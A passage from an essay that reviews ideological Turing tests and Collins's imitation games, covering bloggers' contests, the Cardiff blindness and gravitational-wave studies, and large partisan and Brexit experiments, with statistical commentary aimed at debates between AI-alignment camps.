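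Other readers replied that students can recite memorised answers in any exam. One observed that mathematics teachers deal with this by changing a problem so that only a student who has understood the material can solve it, but doubted that every subject allows this. Austrian economics seems to allow it. Another reader compared the argument for the axiom to asking a sleeper "Are you awake?", getting the answer "No", and concluding that he never sleeps. The argument proves at most that the person denying the axiom is acting at that moment. Austrians can reply that the axiom covers only purposeful behaviour, but Smith's memorised answer does not include this reply, so a judge who asked about the sleeper would have a good chance of catching Smith.

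Scott Alexander described another way imitation can be too easy. A liberal Christian had complained that her honest entry in Libresco's contest did badly because people associate liberalism with atheism. Alexander reasoned that real Christians would therefore write what they thought a typical Christian would say, and so would the atheists imitating them. This would make the atheists' task easier, because they would only have to sound like "a real Christian pretending to be a stereotypical Christian". Libresco replied that she had told entrants to be honest. Alexander answered that he could be honest and still choose whether to stress his hatred of scholastic philosophy or his love of C. S. Lewis. He wanted to see a version in which believers discussed some topics without knowing about any test, and outsiders then imitated them.

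How much a pass proves depends on how often people pass without understanding, and Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. To apply the rule, take the odds that a contestant understands the view and multiply them by how much likelier a pass is with understanding than without it. Suppose the odds start out even. Suppose also that people who understand the view pass 80% of the time and people who only copy its phrases pass 70% of the time. Then

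0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 0.53.

The pass raises the judge's credence that the person understands the view from 50% to about 53%. A failure would be stronger evidence, lowering it to 40%, because copiers fail 30% of the time and people who understand fail 20% of the time. The judge would need 17 passes in a row to get above 90%, even if each test gave a copier a fresh chance of being caught, which is unlikely if the questions are similar. Unfamiliar questions help much more than repetition. If 60% of people who understand the view can answer such a question and only 10% of copiers can, one pass raises the credence from 50% to about 86%, though fewer people pass.

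Contests that report only how often people pass leave out the other figure a judge needs, the pass rate of people known to be copying.

Smith also complained that people seldom run ITTs and mostly use the name as a taunt. He wrote that someone who says an opponent couldn't pass one is usually insisting that the opponent adopt the speaker's terminology or premises before the argument starts. Christiano was not making such a demand when he doubted that Yudkowsky could pass one, but he did not base his doubt on a test either.

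### Understanding opponents or improving their arguments

Rob Bensinger, who later helped write *The Problem*, wants people to keep the ITT in mind during ordinary arguments. *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (Bensinger, 2022) recommends that people trying to settle a disagreement look for cruxes and try to pass each other's ITTs. He finds steelmanning less useful, meaning the construction of the strongest version of an opposing position, whether or not its holders would recognise it. He argues that what another person believes is a question of fact, and that replacing the belief with a better one makes mistakes harder to notice. He objects to the word "charity" because it conflates being friendly with having accurate beliefs about other people. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who found that steelmanned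 versions of his arguments rarely resembled his actual views.

Bensinger cares whether someone can correctly describe an opponent's beliefs and reasoning, not whether they can imitate the opponent's jargon. His standard is closer to a restatement check than to Caplan's contest. A commenter on his post agreed with the aim but thought "ITT" was the wrong name for it, because ITT contests reward style and have people portray a member of a group, whereas people in conversation need to understand one particular person.

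In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, Zack M. Davis (2024) replied that he usually wants to understand the world, not other people's models of it. He could not pass an ITT for Islam or extrasensory perception, but he accepts this because he already has strong reasons to doubt both and no time to learn more. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass an ITT for his views before they criticise him, because that would make it harder for them to point out his mistakes. He sees steelmanning as a normal part of looking for the truth. He often improves a colleague's suggested code change before accepting it, and he sees no reason to treat arguments differently. He would ask for an ITT mainly when he suspected someone of deliberately misrepresenting him.

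One reviewer of Davis's post suggested steelmanning positions and saving ITTs for people one hopes to persuade or work with. The reviewer then admitted that they had just reread the post and still could not pass Davis's ITT well enough to state his case.

Davis is right that nobody needs to pass for a believer before pointing out a flaw. His approach works less well when believers say they rely on trained intuition, as Yudkowsky does. The written argument is then only part of their case, and an outsider who repairs it may remove the part that matters to them. Bensinger made a similar point in the comments on his post, writing that treating steelmanning as a basic virtue makes it harder to understand views with unfamiliar background assumptions. Davis himself recommends an ITT for people who think they are improving an argument but are making it worse.

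Steelmanning skeptics' objections to AI risk could also recover good points that the better-read side has missed. Another commenter noted that people who dismiss the risk may have read little about it because the first arguments they met seemed wrong. Their objections may then look weak only because they don't know the standard replies.

Hannon has different priorities from Davis. He thinks democratic debate can be valuable because it helps citizens understand one another, even if it brings nobody closer to the truth. He also thinks that people who despise each other cannot reason together. He recommends the ITT, which he calls the political Turing test, as an imperfect way to check whether someone has understood an opponent. A Democrat who said that people voted for Donald Trump "because they are stupid" would fail it.

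Hannon says he has not tested whether deliberation produces this understanding, but he cites an experiment by Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues in which participants' empathy for immigrants increased after they discussed immigration for four hours with trained moderators. This result supports his proposal only indirectly, because a person can feel more empathy for immigrants without understanding why a neighbour wants fewer of them.

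### Stating an intuition and having it

On Econlib, Caplan listed the questions most likely to expose his own imitations. Some were about news and current slang, which he doesn't follow. Questions about political emotions would reveal more, because he expected to be bad at imitating feelings he could "barely fathom". So would requests for arguments, because he might get carried away and argue for things that real believers take for granted. He later admitted, in *An ITT I Cannot Pass*, that he could not imitate Smith's view that free-market "dogma" was coming under increasing attack.

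A reader of the Econlib list objected that the ITT was meant to check whether people can state their opponents' beliefs, not whether they can share their opponents' feelings. That limit is fair for a test of arguments, but an intuition consists largely of what a person finds obvious, alarming or not worth discussing, so someone without those reactions has missed much of the intuition.

Hannon's idea of understanding includes some of these reactions. To understand why somebody went to a particular supermarket for bread, he says, one imagines wanting bread and believing that this shop is the best nearby, until the trip seems sensible. An ITT shows only the answers, which a contestant can produce either by imagining the view from inside or by remembering what its holders usually say. One commenter on Bensinger's post said they could pass an opponent's ITT "pretty well" but could not steelman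 the opponent's position, and thought this inability kept them from understanding the opponent.

The judges may not fully understand their own intuitions either. Another commenter warned that an ITT captures what people say about their views but not the underlying logic, because most people are poor at introspection. In *Field Turing Tests* (2013), an economics blogger says he deliberately describes his opponents' positions in ways he knows they dislike. He tells readers that he is describing those positions as he sees them, which may not be how his opponents see them. If he is right about them, an ITT would mark a correct account as a mistake.

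The Monty Hall problem shows that someone can know a conclusion without finding it convincing or being able to apply it. A car is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens another door with no car behind it and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three. Many people can state this and even prove it while still feeling that the chance must be one half. Someone who has only memorised the answer will go wrong if the host instead opens one of the other doors at random and happens not to reveal the car, because switching then wins only half the time.

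The same can happen with an alignment camp's intuitions. A person may say convincingly in an ITT that Yudkowsky wants a design that does no harm however fast an AI improves. But given a new plan, such as having one AI check another's work, that person may not notice where the plan depends on something being improbable, which is what Yudkowsky would look for. Someone else may notice this at once but feel no alarm, because she thinks the probability really is low. She has learned to apply the intuition without finding it compelling. An interrogator who asked about the new plan could tell her apart from the first person, who had learned only the slogan.

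The pull may still matter for work that nobody assigns. Yudkowsky claimed to have noticed the difficulties without being prompted, and people seldom look for problems that don't worry them. An ordinary ITT cannot show whether someone would notice the difficulties unprompted, because the interrogator's questions are themselves prompts.

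## Imitation games judged by practitioners

Noah Smith worried that someone could pass an ITT by memorising a website. Collins's imitation game makes this harder because the judge thinks up the questions and can follow up on an answer that sounds rehearsed. Collins and his colleagues also ask people who have had little contact with a group to pass as members of it. They can then compare pretenders who have spent years with the group with those who rely on guesswork and stereotypes.

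*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021), which later adapted the method, reports that judges typically ask six to eight questions. Each judge gives a verdict, reasons for it and a confidence rating.

The Cardiff researchers call their two set-ups the chance condition and the identify condition. In the chance condition, the pretenders have lived among the group they imitate, so the researchers expect the judges to do no better than chance. In the identify condition, the pretenders lack that exposure, so the judges should be able to identify them. When the topic is blindness, for example, blind people pretend to be sighted in the chance condition, and sighted people pretend to be blind in the identify condition. Blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, but most sighted people rarely talk with blind people. If Collins is right that people can understand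 a practice through talk alone, the blind pretenders should do much better.

The comparison is imperfect because swapping the roles also changes the judges and the group being imitated. Sighted people are a large and varied group, which may make them easier to imitate regardless of what the pretender knows.

### Two ways to keep score

The Cardiff group summarises a set of games with the identification ratio, which is

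(right guesses − wrong guesses) / all judgments.

Unsure judges count in the total but not as right or wrong. A ratio of 1 means every judge identified the pretender, and a ratio near 0 means the judges did no better than chance. The pass rate is the share of games in which the judge failed to identify the pretender. If 12 of 20 judges guess right, 5 guess wrong and 3 are unsure, the identification ratio is (12 − 5)/20, or 0.35, and the pass rate is (5 + 3)/20, or 40%.

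Pass rates are harder to compare between studies than identification ratios, because they depend on how readily judges admit uncertainty. If judges who know nothing all have to guess, about half the pretenders pass, but if they are allowed to say they don't know and all do so, every pretender passes. The identification ratio is about zero in both cases.

### People who have listened all their lives

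Collins, Evans, Ribeiro and Hall published the first experiments designed to test interactional expertise in 2006. They compared colour-blind people pretending to see colours normally with people pretending to have perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it. According to a summary from Cardiff University, judges could not tell the colour-blind participants from people with normal colour vision, but could identify those pretending to have perfect pitch. The researchers attribute the difference to exposure, since colour-blind people hear talk about colour all their lives, while few people spend much time with anyone who has perfect pitch.

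The experiments on people blind from an early age showed the same pattern. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, says the blind did better at passing as sighted than the sighted did at passing as blind, by 86% to 13%, but does not say what the percentages measure. If they were pass rates, sighted judges failed to catch blind pretenders 86% of the time, which is much worse than chance unless many judges were unsure. The numbers make more sense as identification ratios of 0.86 for sighted people pretending to be blind and 0.13 for blind people pretending to be sighted. In that case, if no judge was unsure, judges caught 93% of the sighted pretenders and about 57% of the blind ones.

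The Cardiff group later studied religion and sexuality, which do not involve differences in the senses. In early trials with Cardiff students, straight students were much better at passing as gay than non-churchgoers were at passing as Christians. Reisz (2011), in *Imitation of life*, took this as a sign of how far attitudes to gay people had improved since Turing's time. That may be right, but active Christians may just be harder to imitate, because they share texts and weekly routines that a judge can easily ask about.

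A European Research Council grant of about €2.26 million paid for larger studies from 2011 to 2016. Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* lists eight cooperating universities, from Palermo to Uppsala, and describes plans for many repeat runs in Cardiff. The researchers wanted to know how large a sample they needed before the identification ratio stopped changing much between runs. By 2016 they were playing about 200 games in various countries, partly to measure how well majorities understood minorities.

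Collins reports that white South Africans understood black South Africans much better than the reverse, although scholars had argued that the opposite was true in the United States. This complicates the idea that the less powerful group always knows the other better because it has had to listen more. Collins was still looking for the reason and suggested that changing power relations might have something to do with it. A lopsided score in ITTs between alignment camps would be just as hard to interpret without knowing who had talked to whom.

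Collins and Evans warn that these group scores don't measure any individual's ability. If half the pretenders in a group pass, for instance, all of them may be middling imitators, or half may be excellent and the rest hopeless.

### A sociologist among physicists

Collins himself is the best-known individual case. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016) describes how a specialist in the field wrote seven technical questions and emailed them to Collins and another gravitational wave physicist. A go-between relayed the messages so that nobody could see who had sent them. Nine more gravitational wave physicists then read the completed dialogue, knowing that one of the two players was Collins. Seven said they could not tell which, and two decided that Collins was the physicist. Since nobody was right, the identification ratio was −2/9, or about −0.22.

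*Nature* reported the result in July 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) also said that Collins had fooled the panel, but added that he saw the result as evidence of expertise rather than good bluffing. Collins has since insisted that the test was not a hoax. Some accounts got the result wrong. For example, the blog post *Scientific Expert or Not. Does it matter?* says that seven of the nine judges picked Collins's answers as the physicist's, which would mean that most of the experts found the outsider more convincing than their own colleague.

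Collins and Evans set out the test's restrictions. The questioner could not ask for any mathematics, and nobody asked personal questions, such as who had supervised the player's doctorate or what he wore. The organisers edited the dialogues to remove obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance of the answers.

Most of these rules are reasonable. A question about a doctoral supervisor would have exposed Collins at once without testing his grasp of physics. Editing for style is harder to assess. It gives the organisers some influence over what the judges see, but without it a sociologist's phrasing would have been an easy clue.

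The ban on mathematics is more of a problem. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise*, pointed out that a single mathematical problem would have separated the sociologist from the physicists. The reviewer doubted the book's view that many physicists can do without mathematics, and asked an experimental gravitational wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer also thought that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test, because general experience of doing physics would matter more than knowing what the specialists care about.

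Under the rule, Collins could still show what he most wanted to show, that he could discuss the physics as a physicist would. But the strong interactional hypothesis covers any test that uses language alone, and working through an equation on paper is arguably such a test. The fact that Collins passed therefore supports a narrower claim about qualitative reasoning.

### What nine judges can and cannot show

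How much the verdicts of nine judges prove depends partly on chance. Suppose that all nine must choose and that they are only guessing. The probability that at least eight of them choose correctly is

(9 + 1) / 2<sup>9</sup> = 10/512 ≈ 0.02.

If all nine judges were guessing, seven or more would be right about 9% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. A researcher using that threshold would therefore need at least eight correct answers to conclude that the judges had detected the pretender.

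Now suppose the judges really can tell the difference and each has a 70% chance of being right. The probability that at least eight of them are right is

9 × 0.7<sup>8</sup> × 0.3 + 0.7<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.156 + 0.040 ≈ 0.20.

So the researcher would find no significant sign of detection four times in five, even though the judges were right much more often than chance. A study would need nearly 40 such judges to have an 80% chance of detecting their ability. Passing before a small panel therefore does not prove that the pretender is equivalent to a member of the group.

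In the late 1980s, Collins tried without success to use imitation games to show that women were better than men at spotting men who pretended to be women. Collins and Evans later called those early games noisy and inefficient. With a better design, they found that male and female judges both caught pretenders more often than chance could explain.

None of the nine judges in the gravitational wave test identified Collins, which is a stronger result than simply falling short of eight right answers. If one in four physicists could confidently identify him, there would be only about a 7.5% chance that a panel of nine included none of them. The seven undecided judges may still have had a slight leaning that a forced choice would have revealed.

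All nine judges read one set of seven answers by Collins and one set by a single physicist. If that physicist wrote carelessly, or the way the judges expected a sociologist to write, this would have affected the whole panel, and adding more judges of the same dialogue would not have helped. A better test would use several physicists and more outsiders.

### The repeat in 2015

Collins ran a test of that kind in 2015, when he suspected that his expertise was fading. Sathyaprakash, a professor of physics at Cardiff, wrote eight new questions. One was about whether two teams would measure merging stars equally well if their detectors could see them at the same distance. One detector was more sensitive but worked only above 5 hertz, while the other was less sensitive but worked down to 1 hertz. Answering this requires applying knowledge to a new case, so it is closer to answering a question about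 an unpublished safety scheme than to giving a standard argument.

Nine people answered: Collins, three gravitational wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. The markers saw all 72 answers in random order and scored each from 1 ("Does not know GW physics") to 4 ("Knows GW physics"). Each person gave eight answers, so the maximum total was 32. The table shows the average totals.

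| Who answered | Marked by four other gravitational wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

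The specialists gave Collins 25, close to the 27 they gave their own colleagues and well above the 19 they gave the astronomers. This bears on the Physics World reviewer's argument about refereeing. The astronomers were professional physicists, but they averaged only 2.4 per question, where a 2 meant "unconvincing". The best of them had drawn on seminars, papers read for review and policy committees, and semi-popular articles. General training in physics did not give them the specialists' understanding. But refereeing a paper is a different task from answering questions, and an astronomer with a week to study one might still find an error that Collins would miss.

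The astronomer had read research papers and heard talks, but still did worse than someone who had spent years talking with the specialists. This supports Collins's side of the dispute over whether people can gain interactional expertise by reading, though it is one comparison between people who differed in many other ways.

The two social scientists with no special knowledge of the field scored everyone between 17 and 20, rating all the answers as about equally expert. Two physicists from outside the field, one in optics and one in particle physics, marked the answers later, and their average scores separated experts from non-experts almost as poorly. Similarly, a general audience that can't tell an outsider from a member of an alignment camp may not know what to look for.

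Collins thought his 25 understated how much he had lost, and he learned more from marking other people's answers. He had marked the specialists down on why a future detector should be underground. He remembered that moving air changes the gravitational pull on the mirrors, an effect that a shallow tunnel would reduce. That had been the accepted explanation ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that tiny seismic ripples in the ground mattered more, and avoiding those would require a much deeper tunnel. Collins had missed the change and at first believed all the physicists were wrong.

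A restatement check could miss this kind of honest mistake. Someone who learned a camp's views from its older writing might summarise that writing perfectly and then judge the camp's current members by it.

### The modified imitation game

Arsal and colleagues changed the design to measure the judges' ability more precisely. In the original game, one judge may ask harder questions than another, and a weak answer from the real member can make the pretender look good. The Cardiff blindness study also let people play several roles and treated the resulting data as independent. Arsal and colleagues instead gave every player the same task, kept players and judges separate, and showed the judges one answer at a time.

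Eight blind and eight sighted people each imagined crossing a street at traffic lights and described their thoughts aloud, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Seven of the blind participants had been blind from birth, and the other had lost their sight at age three. The sighted participants had little contact with blind people. This produced 32 descriptions, and 221 judges decided whether each was genuine. The judges were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people who seldom met blind people, and 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around.

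The researchers measured detection with d-prime (d′), a statistic from signal-detection theory. It separates a judge's ability to tell two kinds of answer apart from any general tendency to say "genuine". The formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

A hit is a genuine answer that the judge accepts, and a false alarm is an imitation that the judge accepts. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A judge who accepts imitations as often as genuine answers has a d′ of 0.

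Take the blind judges listening to sighted people who pretended to be blind. The researchers' statistical model implies that a typical blind judge accepted about 83% of the genuine descriptions and 50% of the imitations. Using the unrounded rates,

d′ = 0.944 − 0.007 = 0.937.

That is clearly better than chance, but these judges still believed half of the imitations. They scored this well mostly because they readily recognised members of their own group.

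| Judges | d′ for sighted people pretending to be blind | d′ for blind people pretending to be sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sighted mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Sighted, with little contact with blind people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Members of each group were the best at detecting people who imitated them. Surprisingly, sighted judges could detect blind pretenders, with a d′ of 0.67, although the Cardiff results suggested they would only be guessing. Arsal and colleagues concluded that the blind pretenders lacked the interactional expertise to pass as sighted. They suggested one possible reason is that sighted people can close their eyes to get some idea of blindness, while people blind from birth have never seen.

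The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. A standard formula divides d′ by the square root of 2 to estimate how often a judge would be right if both answers appeared side by side, as in the original game. For a d′ of 0.67, the estimate is 68%. If nine judges that good made one decision each, eight or more would be right only about one time in six. An experiment with a few participants could easily miss an ability that showed up when 136 judges each made 16 decisions about sighted and supposedly sighted speakers.

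Arsal and colleagues sometimes read too much into a null result. They took the blind judges' score of 0.24 for blind pretenders as evidence of guessing because its 95% confidence interval, −0.08 to 0.57, included zero. But the interval also includes 0.40, which they counted as real detection when the mobility specialists achieved it.

The specialists had worked in the field for 13 years on average. They scored higher than other sighted judges at detecting sighted pretenders, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Years spent teaching a group may not teach someone how its members think, or the study may have had too few specialists to detect an effect. The specialists did not take a turn pretending to be blind, so nobody knows whether they would have passed.

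The modified game has its own faults. The judges could not ask questions, which are what make an imitation game hard to pass from memory. The real blind speakers averaged 338 words and their imitators 184, so a judge might have done well by judging the longer descriptions genuine. All the sighted players pretended first and then spoke as themselves, while the blind players did the reverse. Sight also matters a great deal when crossing a street, and blind pretenders might do better on subjects that people more often talk about than describe step by step.

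The study shows that a lifetime of conversation doesn't guarantee a pass, but it doesn't clearly refute the strong interactional hypothesis, because blindness from birth may fall under the exception Collins and Evans make for some congenital conditions.

### How much conversation the successes had

From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, Collins went to nearly every gravitational wave physics conference and workshop, and he spent more time with the physicists than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists. He says that by the late 1990s he could talk fluently with them about the technical side of their work. He passed the test only after most of a decade among them, so we can't tell from the experiment how early he could have passed. The colour-blind and blind pretenders had been listening since childhood.

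Someone who debates a rival alignment camp for an afternoon, or trades essays with it for a month, has had nothing like this exposure. The experiments tested people with years of contact and people with hardly any, but not people in between. No experiment tested newcomers before and after giving some of them months of conversation and others the same material to read. Without a study like that, it is hard to separate the effect of conversation from talent, motivation and whatever else keeps a person in a field for years. Collins's decline is some evidence that contact itself matters, because the comparison is with his earlier self. When he saw the physicists less, he began to make mistakes he would not have made before.

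Collins was most bothered that he no longer knew many of the people in the field, a loss his marks did not reflect. After the first gravitational-wave signal arrived in September 2015, he went through 104 emails he had saved from the first two days. They came from 45 people, and he knew only about 20 of them even roughly. He guessed that he would have known 40 a few years earlier. He often could not tell how seriously to take a message because he didn't know the sender's competence or biases. He thought he could repair most of his technical gaps with a few emails or phone calls, but that getting to know the people again would take years.

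## Written ideological Turing tests on politics, religion and diet

In both Collins's imitation game and Caplan's original ITT, judges question the pretender, but most people who have run an ITT since have skipped live questioning. Contestants write a statement or short essay, and judges read it later and guess whether the writer means it. Researchers can test hundreds of people this way, but judges can't ask follow-up questions.

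### Contests among bloggers

The libertarian law professor Ilya Somin took up Caplan's idea in 2011 by writing a blog post as a liberal. More readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (Somin, 2011), he blamed this partly on his readers knowing he was a libertarian. He had also avoided the harsh language many real liberals use, such as calling free-market advocates apologists for corporations. He had written about absolute poverty rather than inequality because he thought the liberal case on poverty was stronger. The liberal he imitated respected mainstream economics and judged policies by their results, much as Somin does.

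The first problem was enough to spoil the test, because readers who know the author can't be fooled. They can only grade the performance, and they can always find something a real liberal would have put differently. A well-known pessimist who wrote as a skeptic under his own name would have the same problem. So did the organiser of a spoken version at rationalist meetups in Tel Aviv and Jerusalem, where speakers argued each side of a topic for 90 seconds and the audience then guessed their real opinion. One suggested topic was "AI foom", the idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself to superhuman ability. *Ideological Turing Test: Playtest report* notes that guessing is pointless when the audience already knows the speaker's view, and that topics on which nobody knows it are usually less controversial.

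Somin had to choose which kind of liberal to imitate, which is a harder problem because it would remain even if the post were anonymous. He pointed out that a liberal imitating a libertarian would have to choose between someone like Robert Nozick, who argued from natural rights, and someone like David Friedman, who argues from consequences. With either choice, some libertarians could say the liberal had misrepresented them.

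Leah Libresco hid the authors' names. In her first contest, in 2011, fifteen Christians and atheists each answered four questions as an atheist and four as a Christian, and readers voted on who was genuine. Libresco's *Christian Round Winners* gives the results for the answers written as a Christian, which 93 Christians and 85 atheists judged. On average, the eight real Christians convinced 58.5% of the Christian judges, and the six atheists convinced 49.3%. (These averages leave out one entrant whose label in the results is unclear.)

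Individual scores varied far more than the nine-point gap between the two groups. Libresco, who was then an atheist, convinced 78% of the Christian judges, more than any real Christian did. Two other atheists convinced only 23% and 27%, and one real Christian convinced only 30%. With so few entries and such varied scores, the gap between the groups could easily be due to chance. Libresco later became a Catholic, so she may have scored well partly because she already found Christianity attractive.

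The atheist judges found the atheists' imitations of Christians slightly more convincing than the real Christians' answers (55% against 53%). That gap is far too small to prove anything, but it gives no reason to think that outsiders can replace members as judges.

Caplan, one of the judges, described his clues in Econlib's *Judge the Religious Turing Test*. He took references to obscure atheist authors as a sign of a real atheist, and a long discussion of the problem of evil as a sign of a fake, because he thought this argument troubles Christians but had rarely heard atheists make much of it. A pretender can fake the first clue by looking up some names. Avoiding the second is harder because it requires knowing which arguments atheists find worth making. Even with these clues, Caplan was not more than 80% sure about any answer.

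In 2012 Libresco gave each entry its own survey. Judges got tired and dropped out, and she wrote in *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2012) that response rates fell steeply over a round. Later entries therefore had fewer judges, and perhaps a different sort of judge. She also hoped to replace the essays with chat logs one day. In the following year's contest, atheist judges were stricter than Christian judges, according to *Atheist Round Winners [Turing 2013]* (2013). Only six of the eleven entries in the atheist round convinced more than half of the atheist judges, while the Christian judges failed only three entries in their own round. A raw pass rate can therefore depend as much on the judges' strictness as on the pretenders' skill, and it needs comparing with the rate at which the same judges accept genuine members.

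In a 2015 test on diet, members of LessWrong, the rationalist forum, and of a local rationalist group wrote short texts as vegetarians or as omnivores. The organiser chose 13 texts, tossing a coin to decide whether each would be a vegetarian or an omnivore text and choosing at random between genuine writers and impostors. Fifty-three judges then gave the probability that each writer was genuine. They were right 51.1% of the time, about what guessing would produce. On average, they gave impostors a 59% probability of being genuine and gave genuine writers 55%. Vegetarian judges did no better than omnivores, even on the vegetarian texts.

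One judge got 10 of 12 right, after declining to guess on one text. The probability of doing at least that well by guessing is

(66 + 12 + 1) / 2<sup>12</sup> = 79/4096 ≈ 0.019,

so among 53 guessing judges we would expect about one.

The judges were also overconfident. The organiser's scoring rule penalised confident mistakes heavily, and a judge who answered 50% every time would have scored 0. The average judge scored −543, and only eight scored above 0. Choosing probabilities at random would have scored −921 on average. The answer form made the judges look somewhat more overconfident than they were, because it offered only multiples of ten. A judge with a very faint hunch had to choose between 50% and 60%. One judge said afterwards that his 40s and 60s should have been 49s and 51s.

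### Democrats and Republicans

Thirteen texts are too few to show much about people in general. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni and his colleagues ran a far larger test in 2019, published as *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* (Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols, 2024). They recruited 902 Democrats and Republicans online and randomly assigned each to write at least 100 words beginning either "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because", so about half had to lie. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them.

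Another 746 Democrats and Republicans each read 16 of the statements, a mix of real and fake ones from both parties, and earned up to $4 for correctly guessing which were real. Democrats could not tell real Democrats from Republicans pretending to be Democrats, and Republicans did no better with their own party. Readers were about as bad at judging statements from the other party. They also rated how strongly each writer identified with a party, and gave fake and real writers the same ratings, so the pretenders had neither understated nor exaggerated their supposed partisanship.

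This is much firmer evidence than the verdicts of the nine physicists who judged Collins. The readers made almost 12,000 judgments, roughly half of them about statements from their own party. If they had been right even 55% of the time, a study of this size would very probably have shown it.

Readers erred largely by labelling too many statements real. They were also more confident when they believed a statement than when they doubted it, whether or not it was genuine. Democrats were more suspicious of statements from supposed Republicans, but they were equally suspicious of real and fake ones. Writers predicted their success accurately on average, but individual writers' predictions had almost no relation to their own results.

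The researchers then used statistical methods to look for any difference between the fakes and the real statements. Several methods also did no better than chance, but a form of regression that picks out the most informative features of the text was right about 70% of the time. Adding BERT, an older language model that represents each word in its context, improved on that. The fakes therefore differed from the real statements in ways that readers missed, but these differences need not be signs of misunderstanding, because a classifier can use any regular difference, including length or a preference for certain words. A person who tried the test online recognised one real statement because it rambled and included a very specific local story. A contestant in one of Libresco's rounds had also noticed that her true answers were more specific than her invented ones.

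In May 2024 the researchers also gave 48 of the statements to GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. It was even more likely than the human readers to accept fake statements as real, including a crude parody of a Democrat. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence of what AI can detect now.

### Brexit, vaccines and veganism

Three researchers in Sheffield used a different definition of passing. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), whose paper *The Ideological Turing Test* shares its title with Caplan's post, recruited 600 people in Britain, 200 for each of three topics, with each group split evenly between the two sides. Everyone wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that someone on the other side might give. Another 1,200 people, who did not know which side a writer was really on, rated how far they agreed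 with the reasons, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), rather than trying to spot fakes.

A reason passed if people who held the view rated it highly enough. The "relative" standard required a rating at least as high as the average, rounded to a whole number, for reasons written by genuine holders of the view. The "absolute" standard required a 6 ("agree") or a 7 ("strongly agree"). The table shows these ratings for each view.

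| Writers and the view they imitated | Average rating of genuine reasons | Average rating of imitated reasons | Relative pass rate | Absolute pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-vegans arguing for veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Vegans arguing against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% | 32% |
| Remainers arguing for Brexit | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% | 44% |
| Leavers arguing against Brexit | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% | 46% |
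| Vaccine supporters arguing against Covid vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% | 49% |
| Vaccine opponents arguing for Covid vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |

Imitated reasons scored lower than genuine ones in every row, but usually not by much. The largest gaps, over vaccines, were still less than one point on the scale. After allowing for differences between individual writers, raters and reasons, Brand and colleagues found no evidence that either side of any dispute was better at passing by the relative standard.

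How well the vegans did depends heavily on the standard. Non-vegans gave each other's reasons an average rating of 4.49, which rounds to 4, "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan could pass with a reason that left non-vegans indifferent. By the absolute standard, fewer than a third of the vegans' reasons passed, but this probably reflects non-vegans' weak agreement with even their own side's reasons more than any failure by the vegans. Non-vegans even agreed slightly more with the arguments for veganism than with the arguments against it.

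Getting raters to agree with a reason is also different from fooling them about who wrote it. The researchers rewrote third-person reasons in the first person and removed sarcasm and insults. For example, they changed a line about "idiots" who fear becoming magnetic to "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me." They did this to keep raters from guessing which side the writer was on, and it worked, but it also removed the kind of mistake that would expose a pretender in Caplan's contest. The test is closer to a blind check of whether people can restate the reasons their opponents commonly give. The researchers deliberately asked for those reasons rather than the best ones.

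People who passed had a better opinion of their opponents, but often only slightly. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed, but under the relative standard the figures were 58% and 56%. Caplan's claim that passing is a sign of wisdom needs stronger evidence than this.

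Neither study supports Krugman's claim that liberals understand conservatives better than conservatives understand liberals, or Caplan's suspicion that the reverse is true. But Caplan's bet was about people with doctorates in social science, and neither study tested them as a group.

### Results that flatter people less

Brand and colleagues believed that nobody had turned the ITT into a formal measure before them. Robyn Dawes and two colleagues had come close in 1972, when they studied student supporters ("hawks") and opponents ("doves") of the Vietnam War. Both groups wrote statements they thought a typical hawk and a typical dove on campus would endorse. Other hawks and doves then accepted or rejected the statements meant to represent their own side. Econlib's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* quotes the psychologist Clark McCauley's summary of the study.

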